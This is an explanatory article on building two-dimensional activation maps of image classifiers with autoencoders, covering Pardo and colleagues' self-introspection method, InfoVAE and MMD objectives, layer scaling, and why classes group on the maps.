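# Autoencoding a Classifier's Hidden Activations

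## Hidden activations and autoencoders

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, before it produces the scores. A second network, called an autoencoder, can compress those numbers to two, so each picture becomes a point on a plane. The scatter plot of these points is called an activation map.

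Activation maps are a way to explore what people can learn by looking at everything a classifier computes over a whole dataset at once. Many other tools for explaining a classifier work on one picture at a time. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels that most influenced a single output. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, divides the methods for vision networks into two broad groups: attribution methods, which measure how much each part of an input matters for the prediction, and methods that characterise the intermediate representations. Activation maps belong to the second group.

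Telescope surveys look for supernovae and other short-lived objects by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one, and most of the resulting detections are spurious. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate real detections from bogus ones, recorded its last hidden layer for each detection and plotted the results in two dimensions. Real and bogus detections occupied broadly separate regions, with most of the classifier's errors near the border. The bogus region also contained groups that the two training labels do not distinguish. Over-subtracted images were in one area, and the paired bright and dark residues left by misaligned images were in another. These groups would be hard to find from explanations of single images. However, the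 researchers picked the sample images for their figure by hand, so it shows the groups' locations only approximately.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

The simplest classifier of this sort is the multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network. In the notation of Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, the preprint that joined autoencoders to this problem, it is a chain of identical steps:

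h_0 = φ(W_0 x + b_0)

h_i = φ(W_i h_(i−1) + b_i)

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, and h_i lists the output of each unit, or artificial neuron, in hidden layer i. W_i is a table of weights, b_i is a list of constants called biases, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The output layer has the same form. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps to reduce the classifier's errors on labelled examples.

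A small example of the chain starts with a picture of nine pixels in three rows, with values from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. A handwritten digit 1 fills the middle column with the values 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 and leaves the rest blank. The example network, which tells the digit 1 from the digit 0, has two hidden layers of two units each, with hand-picked weights. Here φ is the ELU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number u into e^u − 1.

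Unit A subtracts 1 from the sum of the middle column, giving 1.70. Unit B subtracts the centre pixel from half the sum of the two outer columns, giving −1.0, which ELU turns into −0.63. In the next layer, unit C computes A − B = 2.33, and unit D computes B − A/2 = −1.48, which ELU turns into −0.77. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps C − D to a value between 0 and 1, giving 0.96 as the output for "1". Applying it to D − C gives 0.04 as the output for "0".

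The table also includes a fainter 1, with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 in the middle column, and a 0 drawn as a ring of full ink around a blank centre.

| Picture | A | B | C | D | Output "1" | Output "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark 1 | 1.70 | −0.63 | 2.33 | −0.77 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Faint 1 | 1.20 | −0.55 | 1.75 | −0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Ring 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.86 | 2.50 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Each row's four hidden numbers form the activation vector h for that picture. Unit A alone would put the faint 1 next to the 0, since 1.20 is closer to 1.00 than to 1.70. But when whole vectors are compared, the two 1s are 0.78 apart, while the dark 1 is 5.88 from the 0. This is the basic reason for recording many units together. Real vectors are much longer. The digit classifier of Pardo and colleagues has twelve hidden layers of 200 units, so each picture yields 2,400 numbers.

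Most image classifiers also contain convolutional layers, which multiply the number of hidden activations. A unit in a perceptron has a separate weight for every number in the layer below it, while a convolutional unit has weights only for a small window of the image, commonly three by three pixels across all colour channels. The layer applies this set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Each filter's outputs form a new image, called a channel, and the layer stacks the channels of all its filters.

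A convolutional layer can produce many activations from few weights. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) used a network for small colour photographs whose first layer has 32 filters, each with 27 weights and a bias, for 896 parameters in total. Applied at every position of a 32 × 32 picture, with padding at the edges, these filters produce 32,768 activations. The network's four convolutional layers together produce 98,304 activations, while its two fully connected hidden layers, which work like the layers of a perceptron, produce 4,608. Rauber and colleagues recorded only fully connected layers in their convolutional networks, as did Pardo and colleagues, so in these studies "everything the classifier computes" covers only the last few layers of a convolutional classifier.

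Three public collections of small images recur in this literature, each with ten classes:

- MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28.
- SVHN holds colour photographs of house-number digits, 32 by 32.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of ten kinds of object, trucks and automobiles among them, also 32 by 32.

MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ a good deal in difficulty. Rauber and colleagues used nearly the same convolutional design on all three and got test accuracies of 99.62%, 93.76% and 79.19%, respectively.

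### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction*, give the standard definition and credit it to a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. It has two parts. The encoder f turns the input into a short list of numbers, the code z, and the decoder g turns the code back into something of the original length. When the inputs are activation vectors, this reads

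z = f(h), ĥ = g(z)

and training minimises the squared reconstruction error, the sum of ‖h − ĥ‖² over all the vectors in the dataset. Both parts are ordinary multilayer networks. The code for an activation map has two entries, which serve directly as the coordinates of a point.

If an encoder gives two pictures the same code, the decoder must return the same vector for both, and the best choice is their average. With the toy vectors, the squared error is 0.15 per picture when the two 1s share a code and 8.65 per picture when the dark 1 and the 0 do. An autoencoder with little room in its code will therefore tend to preserve the large differences between vectors and lose the small ones.

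The autoencoder is trained without class labels, so if the points of a map fall into groups by class, the grouping must come from the activations. However, the training objective does not reward such grouping. Jia and colleagues point out that a code fitted only for reconstruction may retain variation that helps to copy the input but not to separate clusters.

Doimo gives some grounds for thinking that thousands of activations could survive compression to a handful of numbers. Describing how a dataset varies inside a network typically takes far fewer coordinates than a layer has units. Doimo found that in wide networks, the units of the last hidden layer tend to split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. This redundancy appeared only in networks that were trained with regularisation (a restraint on the weights during training) and had reached zero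 training error, and it does not establish that two numbers are enough.

*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) notes that a standard autoencoder places no explicit constraint on its codes. They can lie anywhere on the plane, at any scale, with wide gaps between them. The decoder was not trained on codes from those gaps, so its output there may not resemble any real activation vector.

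The variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this by adding a second term to the training objective, which pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution. This is usually the standard normal distribution, a round cloud centred on the origin, in which about 86% of points in two dimensions lie within a distance of 2. In the original VAE, the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each input instead of a single point, and the decoder works from a random draw from that distribution. Pardo and colleagues used a variant, the InfoVAE, whose extra term uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare the codes as a group with random samples from the normal distribution. Both designs place the codes in a compact region of known shape, where averages and densities are easy to calculate. But the extra term also pulls the codes towards a single round cloud for reasons unrelated to the classifier, and that is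 not the natural shape for ten well-separated classes.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Autoencoders are one of several projection methods, which place high-dimensional points in two dimensions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, and three other methods it covers are relevant to activation maps.

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early twentieth century. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A two-dimensional map uses the first two directions. No other linear projection to two dimensions keeps more of the variance or has a smaller reconstruction error, which makes PCA the linear counterpart of the autoencoder.

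*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE, which moves points around a plane until close neighbours in the original space are also close neighbours on the map. The method is not designed to preserve all distances, and large distances in the original data have little influence on the result.

UMAP (McInnes et al., 2018) also concentrates on neighbours. It builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then searches for a layout of that graph in the plane. Neighbouring points attract each other more strongly than in t-SNE, so clusters usually look tighter.

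Standard t-SNE and UMAP are non-parametric, meaning that they learn positions for the points they started with but no function from activation vectors to the plane. Adding a new picture therefore requires running the procedure again or using an approximation. An autoencoder learns an explicit function in each direction. The encoder places a new activation vector on an existing map in one pass, and the decoder returns an estimated activation vector for any position on the map, including one where no data point lies.

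PCA also has this advantage, within the limits of a linear map. In *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020) trained a neural network to output UMAP's positions instead of optimizing the positions directly. The network can place new data quickly, and its results were comparable to those of ordinary UMAP. Mapping positions back to the original data still requires a decoder. Someone who wants only a picture of a fixed dataset therefore needs another reason to choose an autoencoder over t-SNE or UMAP.

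De Bodt and colleagues regard all such pictures as exploratory tools. A map can suggest a hypothesis about the data, which other methods should then test.

### From output plots to joined hidden layers

Researchers tried to plot what classifiers compute before modern deep learning. Włodzisław Duch's *Coloring black boxes*, a 2003 conference paper that he posted online in 2018, plots the output layer. Duch assigned each of K classes to a corner of a regular polygon and projected the K output values linearly onto the plane. An input that scores 1 for its class and 0 for the rest lands exactly on that class's corner. Doubtful cases fall between corners, or near the centre if no output is strong.

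The main example was a set of 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, with 13 chemical measurements for each. Duch trained two networks that both made no errors on the training data and whose plots looked much alike, with nearly every wine on its proper corner. One of them did significantly worse on new data. In its plot a few wines stood apart from their groups, and it misclassified new samples close to those wines. Duch also plotted slightly noisy copies of the wines, which showed another difference that an accuracy figure alone would have hidden. Without regularisation, some of the copies moved from the corners towards the centre, into regions where every output was weak. With regularisation, they stayed near the right corners and the networks became less overconfident.

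The polygon can place very different outputs at the same point, a defect that any flat map can share. With three classes, an input that scores 0 on every output and an input that scores 1 on every output both land on the centre, although the network recognises no class in the first and every class in the second.

Pardo and colleagues, who cite this work, remark that it ignored the hidden layers, which is true of the 2003 paper. But Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, also plotted hidden units, using a projection onto a lattice of hypercube corners, and applied this method to small networks of a different type.

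In the 2010s, plots of hidden layers, often made with t-SNE, became common in machine learning papers. According to Rauber and colleagues, these early plots served mostly as illustrations and high-level evidence that a model worked. Their own study was among the first to examine in detail what such plots show about a classifier, usually one layer at a time.

In 2019, Pardo and colleagues changed this approach by joining the recorded hidden layers into a single activation vector and using a variational autoencoder to map these vectors. Each point then represents an input's passage through all the recorded layers. They said they preferred the autoencoder to t-SNE because it provides an explicit function, so once trained it can respond to incoming data in real time. They called the method self-introspection.

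## Building a map from a classifier's activations

To build a map, Pardo and colleagues train a classifier, record the activations of its hidden layers for every picture, and join each picture's activations into one vector. They then train an autoencoder to compress each vector into a two-number code, and a small third network to predict the classifier's error from that code. They did this for one classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, with network designs they describe as illustrative.

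### The two classifiers

The MNIST classifier takes 784 pixel values, has twelve hidden layers of 200 ELU units and ends in ten sigmoid outputs, one per digit. Training minimises half the squared distance between the ten outputs and a target that is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Pardo and colleagues ran 30 cycles of 3,000 steps with 128 pictures per step, or about 190 passes through the 60,000 training digits. They applied dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step so that the network does not depend on any single one. The classifier reached 96.57% accuracy, misclassifying 343 of the 10,000 test digits.

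For CIFAR-10, Pardo and colleagues adapted a network from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), which had shown that a classifier built only from convolutional layers could match more complicated designs. The adapted version has six convolutional layers, with 96 filters in each of the first three and 192 in each of the others. It then averages each channel over the whole picture and passes the averages through three dense (fully connected) layers of 512 units. Pardo and colleagues added these dense layers to the original design, and the autoencoder receives activations only from them.

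This classifier reached 76.2% accuracy, almost 15 percentage points below the 90.92% that Springenberg and colleagues got with their best version trained without extra, altered copies of the pictures. Pardo and colleagues suggest that the added dense layers may explain the shortfall. The layers probably don't explain all of it, because Springenberg and colleagues also tried fully connected layers at the top of their networks and lost only 0.5 to 1 point, though the two arrangements differ in detail. The CIFAR-10 map therefore describes a rather weak classifier, which got 2,380 of 10,000 test pictures wrong.

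### From activations to a code and an error estimate

Once the classifier is ready, each picture passes through it again to produce an activation vector, which has 2,400 entries for MNIST and 3 × 512 = 1,536 for CIFAR-10.

The autoencoder has the same design for both datasets. Three layers of 200 ELU units lead down to the code, and three more lead back up to a vector of the original length. The two code units and the final layer are linear, so they can take any value. The sizes of the three networks for MNIST follow from the widths of their layers:

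| Network | Layer widths | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 784, then 12 layers of 200, then 10 | 601,210 |
| Autoencoder | 2,400, 200, 200, 200, 2, 200, 200, 200, 2,400 | 1,124,402 |
| Error estimator | 2, 200, 200, 200, 1 | 81,201 |

The autoencoder is nearly twice as large as the classifier it describes. Most of its weights (960,000) connect the 2,400 activations to the first 200-unit layer and the last 200-unit layer to the 2,400 reconstructed values. The resources the method needs therefore grow almost in proportion to the length of the activation vector.

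A network of this size could in principle overfit the training vectors, but the encoder also gives sensible positions to pictures it was not trained on. Pardo and colleagues plotted both the training and test sets, and the classes grouped in both.

The last network, the error estimator, receives only the two code values. The classifier's error on the same picture is e = ½‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the correct answer and ŷ the classifier's output. The estimator predicts the base-10 logarithm of this error because the errors range over several orders of magnitude. For the dark 1, the small example network's outputs were 0.96 and 0.04, which gives e = ½(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.0016 and a logarithm of −2.8. If the same outputs came from a picture of a 0, the error would be 0.92 and the logarithm about −0.04. Pardo and colleagues use the negative of the prediction as a measure of confidence.

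The estimator doesn't receive the picture or the full vector, so it can only learn the typical size of the error at each position on the map. Two pictures with the same code get the same estimate, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other.

The same steps can also show how a classifier changes during training. Pardo and colleagues stored the MNIST activations over all 30 cycles and trained one autoencoder on the complete record, so that each digit traces a path across the map. This requires a single autoencoder because two trained separately can place the same vectors in quite different positions, and a path that switched between them would be meaningless.

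### Keeping the measurement separate from the classifier

Training uses gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The computer calculates them by working backwards from the error through every network that contributed to it, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. This isn't a problem when the classifier, autoencoder and estimator are trained in sequence, because the weights of the finished networks stay fixed. But if all three are trained together, the autoencoder's error would also change the classifier.

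Pardo and colleagues therefore stop the gradients at three points. Values still pass forward through each point, but no correction passes back.

The first stop-gradient is between the classifier's hidden layers and the autoencoder. Without it, the classifier's weights would shift to make the activations easier to reconstruct. In an extreme case, they could shrink every activation towards zero, since an autoencoder can copy a vector of zeros perfectly. The classifier's own training would counteract this, but the weights would still be a compromise between classification and reconstruction, so the map would show a classifier altered by the autoencoder's training.

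The second is between the code and the estimator. The error e depends on the correct label, so gradients from the estimator would carry information about the labels into the encoder. The encoder would then move pictures with similar errors closer together, and any grouping on the map could come partly from the labels.

The third stop is between the classifier's output and its error, e, which is the estimator's target. The estimator's loss is the difference between its prediction and e, so training can reduce the loss by changing either one. Without the stop, the classifier could change its outputs to make its errors more predictable, even if the errors didn't get smaller.

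Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had the same concern about a simpler tool. Their probes are linear classifiers, each trained to predict the label from one layer of a network. They compare the probes to thermometers and block gradients from the probes to the network, so that training the probes doesn't change it.

### The InfoVAE objective

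The training objective of the InfoVAE combines the reconstruction error with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the codes and a standard normal distribution:

L = ½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · MMD(q, p)

with the first term averaged over the pictures. Here q is the distribution of the codes over the dataset, p is the standard normal distribution, and λ is a weight that sets the balance between the terms. The MMD measures how much two sets of points differ:

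MMD(q, p) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(z, s)]

In this formula, E means an average, z and z′ are two codes, and s and s′ are two random samples from p. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If codes and samples follow the same distribution, the average similarity is the same between two codes, between two samples, and between a code and a sample, so the three terms cancel.

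The table shows this calculation for four arrangements of codes in the plane with σ = 1. The average similarity of two normal samples is always 0.33.

| Arrangement of the codes | Code to code | Code to sample | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal cloud | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| All codes at the origin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Normal cloud three times too wide | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Ten tight clusters on a ring of radius 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

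The last row is the most interesting for activation maps. Ten separate clusters incur almost no penalty, even though they look nothing like a normal cloud, because a kernel this wide is barely sensitive to the gaps between them. With a narrower kernel, the same clusters would have a larger penalty relative to the other arrangements. The normal distribution therefore constrains the map's overall size and position more than its fine structure, but the strength of the constraint depends on σ.

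The map's shape also depends on λ. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD cannot exceed 2, while a squared error summed over 2,400 activations can easily reach the hundreds. Averaging the squared error over the activations instead of summing it has the same effect as multiplying λ by 2,400. Pardo and colleagues name the two terms of their objective but don't give λ or the kernel, so another group could follow their description closely and still get a map with a different shape.

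The design comes from Zhao, Song and Ermon (2019), in *InfoVAE*, first posted as a preprint in 2017. The reference that Pardo and colleagues give for it leads instead to a 2018 paper in *Optics Letters* about measuring the optical properties of tissue, whose first author is a different Zhao. The general InfoVAE objective, written as a quantity to minimise, is

L = E[−log p(h | z)] + (1 − α) · E[KL(q(z | h) ‖ p(z))] + (α + λ − 1) · D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

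The first term is the reconstruction error in probabilistic form. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the codes for a single input with the normal distribution. In the last term, D compares the codes for all inputs, taken together, with the normal distribution. With α = 0 and λ = 1, the last term disappears and the objective is that of the ordinary variational autoencoder. With α = 1, the middle term disappears, and if D is the MMD, the objective has the form that Pardo and colleagues use. This case fits their autoencoder, which has two linear units at its narrowest point and no separate output for a spread, so each picture gets one exact code.

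*A Tutorial on Information Maximizing Variational Autoencoders (InfoVAE)*, from the Ermon Group, gives two reasons to prefer the group comparison (MMD). First, the middle term encourages the encoder to give every input the same distribution of codes, and such codes carry no information about the input. Second, the ordinary objective can push codes too far apart when the dataset is small. With only two data points, −1 and 1, it keeps improving as their codes move infinitely far apart, because the decoder can more easily distinguish distant codes. Raising the weight on the middle term would make the first problem worse, but with the MMD, the Ermon Group could set the weight to 500 and the codes stayed near the origin.

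### Layers on different scales

When layers are joined into one vector, units with large activations count for more in the reconstruction error, because the error sums squared differences over all units. This problem does not occur when each layer has its own map.

Suppose a classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units each, and activations have a standard deviation of 2 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. The first layer then contributes 200 × 4 = 800 to the total variance, and the second contributes 200 × 0.04 = 8. Suppose also that each layer varies along a single direction, independently of the other, and that the code can describe only one of them. The remaining error is 8 if the code describes the first layer and 800 if it describes the second. Training will therefore produce a code for the first layer, which accounts for 99% of the variance but contains nothing about the second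 layer. If only the second layer separated 4s from 9s, the map would mix them. Dividing each layer's activations by their standard deviation makes both layers contribute 200, so training favors neither.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, point out that a unit ranging from 0 to 1 may matter as much as one ranging from 0 to 10, because the next layer can multiply a unit by a large or a small weight. They therefore divide each unit's activations by its largest absolute activation over the dataset. They do not subtract the mean, because they want zero to keep meaning that a feature is absent. One weakness is that a single extreme picture can set the scale for a unit.

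Recent work on language models usually rescales whole layers or vectors. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that the typical length of activation vectors varied over several orders of magnitude between parts of the network, and divides each set of activations by a constant. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a single model that reconstructs the outputs of many layers. It normalises each layer to make the errors comparable, then sums the errors over the layers, as happens when the error is computed on a joined vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes experiments on models that read and reconstruct several sets of activations, with either one scale for all the outputs or a separate scale for each.

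Even when activations stay on their original scale, researchers can report the result in a form that doesn't depend on that scale. For this reason, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance explained by an autoencoder trained on a vision model, which was 99.78% on test pictures. That autoencoder's code has 8,192 numbers, so the figure doesn't indicate how well a code of two numbers would do. A vector that joins several layers needs a separate figure for each layer, because a high total can hide a layer that the code ignores completely, as the example with two layers shows.

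Pardo and colleagues do not mention rescaling the vector or report a reconstruction error. The twelve MNIST layers have the same width and activation function, which probably limits the differences between them, but the published results do not show whether a few layers determined the map.

### What it would take to include the convolutional layers

The CIFAR-10 map covers 1,536 activations, and they all come after the network has averaged its channels over the picture. Most of the classifier's work on edges, textures and shapes happens earlier. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the convolutional layers to later research. If those layers pad their inputs at the edges so that only the steps of two pixels shrink the picture, the full vector would have these parts:

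| Layers | Output of each layer | Activations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional, 96 filters | 32 × 32 × 96 | 196,608 |
| 1 convolutional, 96 filters, step of two | 16 × 16 × 96 | 24,576 |
| 2 convolutional, 192 filters | 16 × 16 × 192 | 98,304 |
| 1 convolutional, 192 filters, step of two | 8 × 8 × 192 | 12,288 |
| 3 dense | 512 | 1,536 |
| All | | 333,312 |

The recorded layers make up less than half a percent of this total. An autoencoder of the same design for the full vector would need about 134 million weights, roughly 80 times as many as the classifier has. The full activations for 50,000 training pictures would take up about 67 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 0.3 gigabytes for the dense layers.

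Scaling would also become harder. Even if every unit had the same variance, the first convolutional layer would contribute 192 times as much to the reconstruction error as a dense layer, because it has 192 times as many units. Giving the layers equal influence would require dividing each layer's activations by the square root of that layer's total variance.

Autoencoders can encode long vectors. *Unsupervised Classification of Single-Molecule Data with Autoencoders and Transfer Learning* (2020) describes autoencoders that compress 9,216 or 25,088 features from pretrained image classifiers into two numbers. But those features come from one stage of each network, and the full CIFAR-10 vector is more than 13 times as long as the larger set.

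Pooling can shorten the vector by replacing all the values in a channel with a summary, such as their average. The six convolutional layers have 864 channels in total, so with one average per channel, the vector for the whole network would have 864 + 1,536 = 2,400 numbers, which happens to be the length of the MNIST vector. Pooling discards where in the picture a feature occurred. Bäuerle and colleagues consider this an advantage when the aim is to find concepts, since an animal is the same concept wherever it appears in the picture.

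The choice of summary affects which pictures are grouped together. Bäuerle and colleagues compared four summaries by grouping pictures with similar activations in several networks. In an early layer of the Inception V3 classifier, the maximum of each channel put pictures with an artificial white background in the same group as ordinary pictures with bright areas. The average separated the two kinds but split the pictures with white backgrounds into three groups. Using the average and standard deviation together kept most of the pictures with white backgrounds in one group of their own, because a few strong responses and many weak ones can have the same average but differ in spread. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, recording both the average and the standard deviation would raise the vector to 3,264 numbers, which is still manageable.

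Another option is to keep only a random subset of the activations. Alain and Bengio did this for Inception v3, where some layers had a few million activations and a single probe would have taken up several gigabytes. They used the same subset for every picture, so each entry of the shortened vector always referred to the same unit. They also considered learning a projection to fewer dimensions but advised against it, because the projection's weight matrix could itself be larger than the probe.

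*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) samples activations differently. For each of a million pictures, the researchers chose one position at random and recorded all the channels there, one layer at a time. Each vector then has perhaps 512 numbers. But each point on the resulting map represents a patch of a picture, so the map shows what kinds of features the layer responds to, not how the network handled a whole picture.

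A third possibility is to give each layer its own encoder and combine the results in a shared code. The crosscoders in *fmxcoders* (2026) do this for language models. Every layer has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoders reconstruct all the layers from a single code. Separate encoders do not save anything by themselves, because if each one is just a table of weights and the model adds up their outputs, the calculation is the same as multiplying the joined vector by one large table. The saving would come from encoders suited to each layer. For instance, a small convolutional encoder could reuse its filters across the picture and reduce each layer to a few dozen numbers before a dense network combined them into two.

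The layers can also be kept separate. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose layers all read from and write to a running vector of 4,096 numbers. They recorded this vector at 64 stages for each text and treated every stage as a separate example, so each text becomes a path of 64 points. This method requires vectors of equal length, but the layers of a convolutional classifier usually produce vectors of different lengths.

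Fernando and Guitchounts's results may show the scaling problem. Activations in the model grew from stage to stage, and the autoencoder explained the least variance in the early stages, where activations were smallest. An unscaled error would have this effect. However, they also found with PCA that variance in the early stages was spread over more dimensions, which would make those stages harder to compress on any scale.

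### A robot controller with a 50-number code

A code does not have to be small enough to plot. In *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020) trained a variational autoencoder on the activations of a network that controls a simulated robot arm, then fed the code back to the controller as an input. They do not cite Pardo and colleagues, although the method and its name are similar.

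The robot had to pick up a block and place it at a target. One part of the controller turns observations into features through two fully connected layers, with 256 units in all. Another part, the actor-critic, learns by trial and error when to approach, grasp and retract. Pitsillos and colleagues recorded the 256 activations during 2,000 demonstration episodes and trained the autoencoder to compress them to 50 numbers. The autoencoder used the ordinary variational objective, with a Kullback–Leibler term for each input, so the encoder returned a mean and a spread for each of the 50 numbers. To see the codes, they had to project them further with t-SNE. The projection showed no clear groups, but the three behaviours blended into each other in the order the robot performs them.

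The original controller took about 2,000 episodes to reach a success rate of 80%. With the 50 means as an additional input, it took about 700. It also reached roughly 80% in 700 episodes when the means were its only input, which suggests that the code retained most of what the task required. The controller learned fastest, in around 600 episodes, when the spreads were added. Random draws from the code distribution brought no improvement.

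These figures cannot separate the value of the compressed activations from the value of a bigger network. Pitsillos and colleagues kept adjusting the encoder while the actor-critic learned, so the encoder became part of the controller and gave it trainable layers that the original lacked. Pardo and colleagues prevent this with gradient stops. No version in the comparison had equally large extra layers without the autoencoder's training.

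Pardo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that studying a network with another network did not seem to have been considered before. Alain and Bengio's probes are an earlier example, if a single trained layer counts as a network. Pitsillos and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali that is an older and closer example, in which one network learned to reconstruct the activations of another.

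## Why the points group by class

Pardo and colleagues gave their autoencoder no labels, yet the ten digits occupy largely separate regions on their MNIST map. Most of the misclassified digits lie between these regions or at their edges. For example, a handwritten 4 that the classifier mistook for a 2 produced weak activations, and its code lies between the regions for 4 and 2. A 6 that the classifier mistook for a 4 activated units typical of both digits, and its code lies about halfway between the two regions.

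The CIFAR-10 map has regions too, but they overlap more. Many cats lie inside the dog region and vice versa, so some errors are far from any region's edge.

Pardo and colleagues' map of the 30 training cycles shows the path of each MNIST digit as a line that starts grey and gradually takes on the colour of its class. The lines move apart from cycle to cycle, but some end up better separated than others, perhaps because some pictures are harder to classify.

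Pardo and colleagues argue that the points group by class because an accurate classifier must turn every picture of a 4 into nearly the same ten output numbers, however differently people write the digit. It does this gradually, layer by layer, so they expect the activations of the 4s to become more and more alike from the first layer to the last. Similar activation vectors get similar codes, so the 4s end up close together on the map.

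The maps fit this hypothesis, but two simpler causes could also produce the groups. An accurate classifier has to separate its classes by the last hidden layer, whatever the earlier layers do. Pictures of the same digit also resemble each other before a classifier processes them.

### What accuracy guarantees

The output layer of the MNIST classifier computes the output for digit k as

ŷ_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

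where h is the last hidden layer, w_k holds the weights for that output and σ is the sigmoid function. An output above 0.9 requires w_k · h + b_k to be above 2.2, and an output below 0.1 requires it to be below −2.2. Suppose the output for "4" is above 0.9 for a picture of a 4 and below 0.1 for a picture of a 9. Their last-layer activations h and h′ must then satisfy w_4 · (h − h′) > 4.4, so the distance between them is more than 4.4/‖w_4‖.

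An accurate classifier must separate the classes to some degree in its last hidden layer. If a map of that layer showed no separation, the autoencoder would be the likely cause.

A classifier can be accurate without giving similar activations to pictures of the same class. In the small example network, both outputs depend only on the difference C − D, so adding 10 to both C and D would move the activation vector a long way without changing the outputs. The MNIST classifier has 200 units in its last hidden layer and only ten outputs, so the activations can vary in at least 190 independent directions without affecting any output. Pictures of the same digit could be scattered widely along those directions, or form several distant groups. Inferring similar activations from equal outputs therefore depends on what training tends to do.

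Accuracy constrains the earlier layers even less. Two pictures with different outputs cannot have identical activations in any layer, because the later layers compute the output from those activations. But the classes could remain interleaved, like two spirals wound around each other, until layers near the end separate them.

A point's position can also differ from what the classifier's output would suggest. Rauber and colleagues found two SVHN training pictures of a 7 that their convolutional network classified correctly but that fell among the 1s in a map of its last-layer activations. Both pictures look like 1s. The researchers suspect that the output layer had learned to work around an unsuitable representation, and that this workaround might fail on similar new pictures. The same map split each digit into dark and light subgroups, although the classifier gives both the same label.

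### Raw pixels and untrained networks

To find out how much of the grouping comes from training, researchers can make the same kind of map from the raw pixels, or from a network with random weights. Rauber and colleagues did both for MNIST and measured the results by the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its own class, averaged over all points. If five of the six neighbours of a 4 are also 4s, that point scores 83%. With ten equally common classes, a random arrangement would score about 10%.

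Their maps are t-SNE plots of 2,000 pictures, mostly from the test sets. The perceptrons have four hidden layers of 1,000 units each and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Dataset | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% |
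| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67% |
| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% |

The raw MNIST pixels already form clear groups, since people write most 0s with ink in roughly the same places. The untrained network also scored high, only about five points lower. This is more surprising because, as Rauber and colleagues note, one might expect random weights to destroy much of the structure.

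The mathematics of random layers explains why. If a wide ReLU layer has random weights and zero biases, two inputs at an angle θ (in radians) produce activation vectors at an angle θ′ given approximately by

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

A larger angle before the layer always gives a larger angle after it. Two pictures 30° apart end up about 24° apart after four such layers, and two pictures 60° apart end up about 39° apart. So random layers bring all the pictures closer together but roughly preserve which ones are closest to each other.

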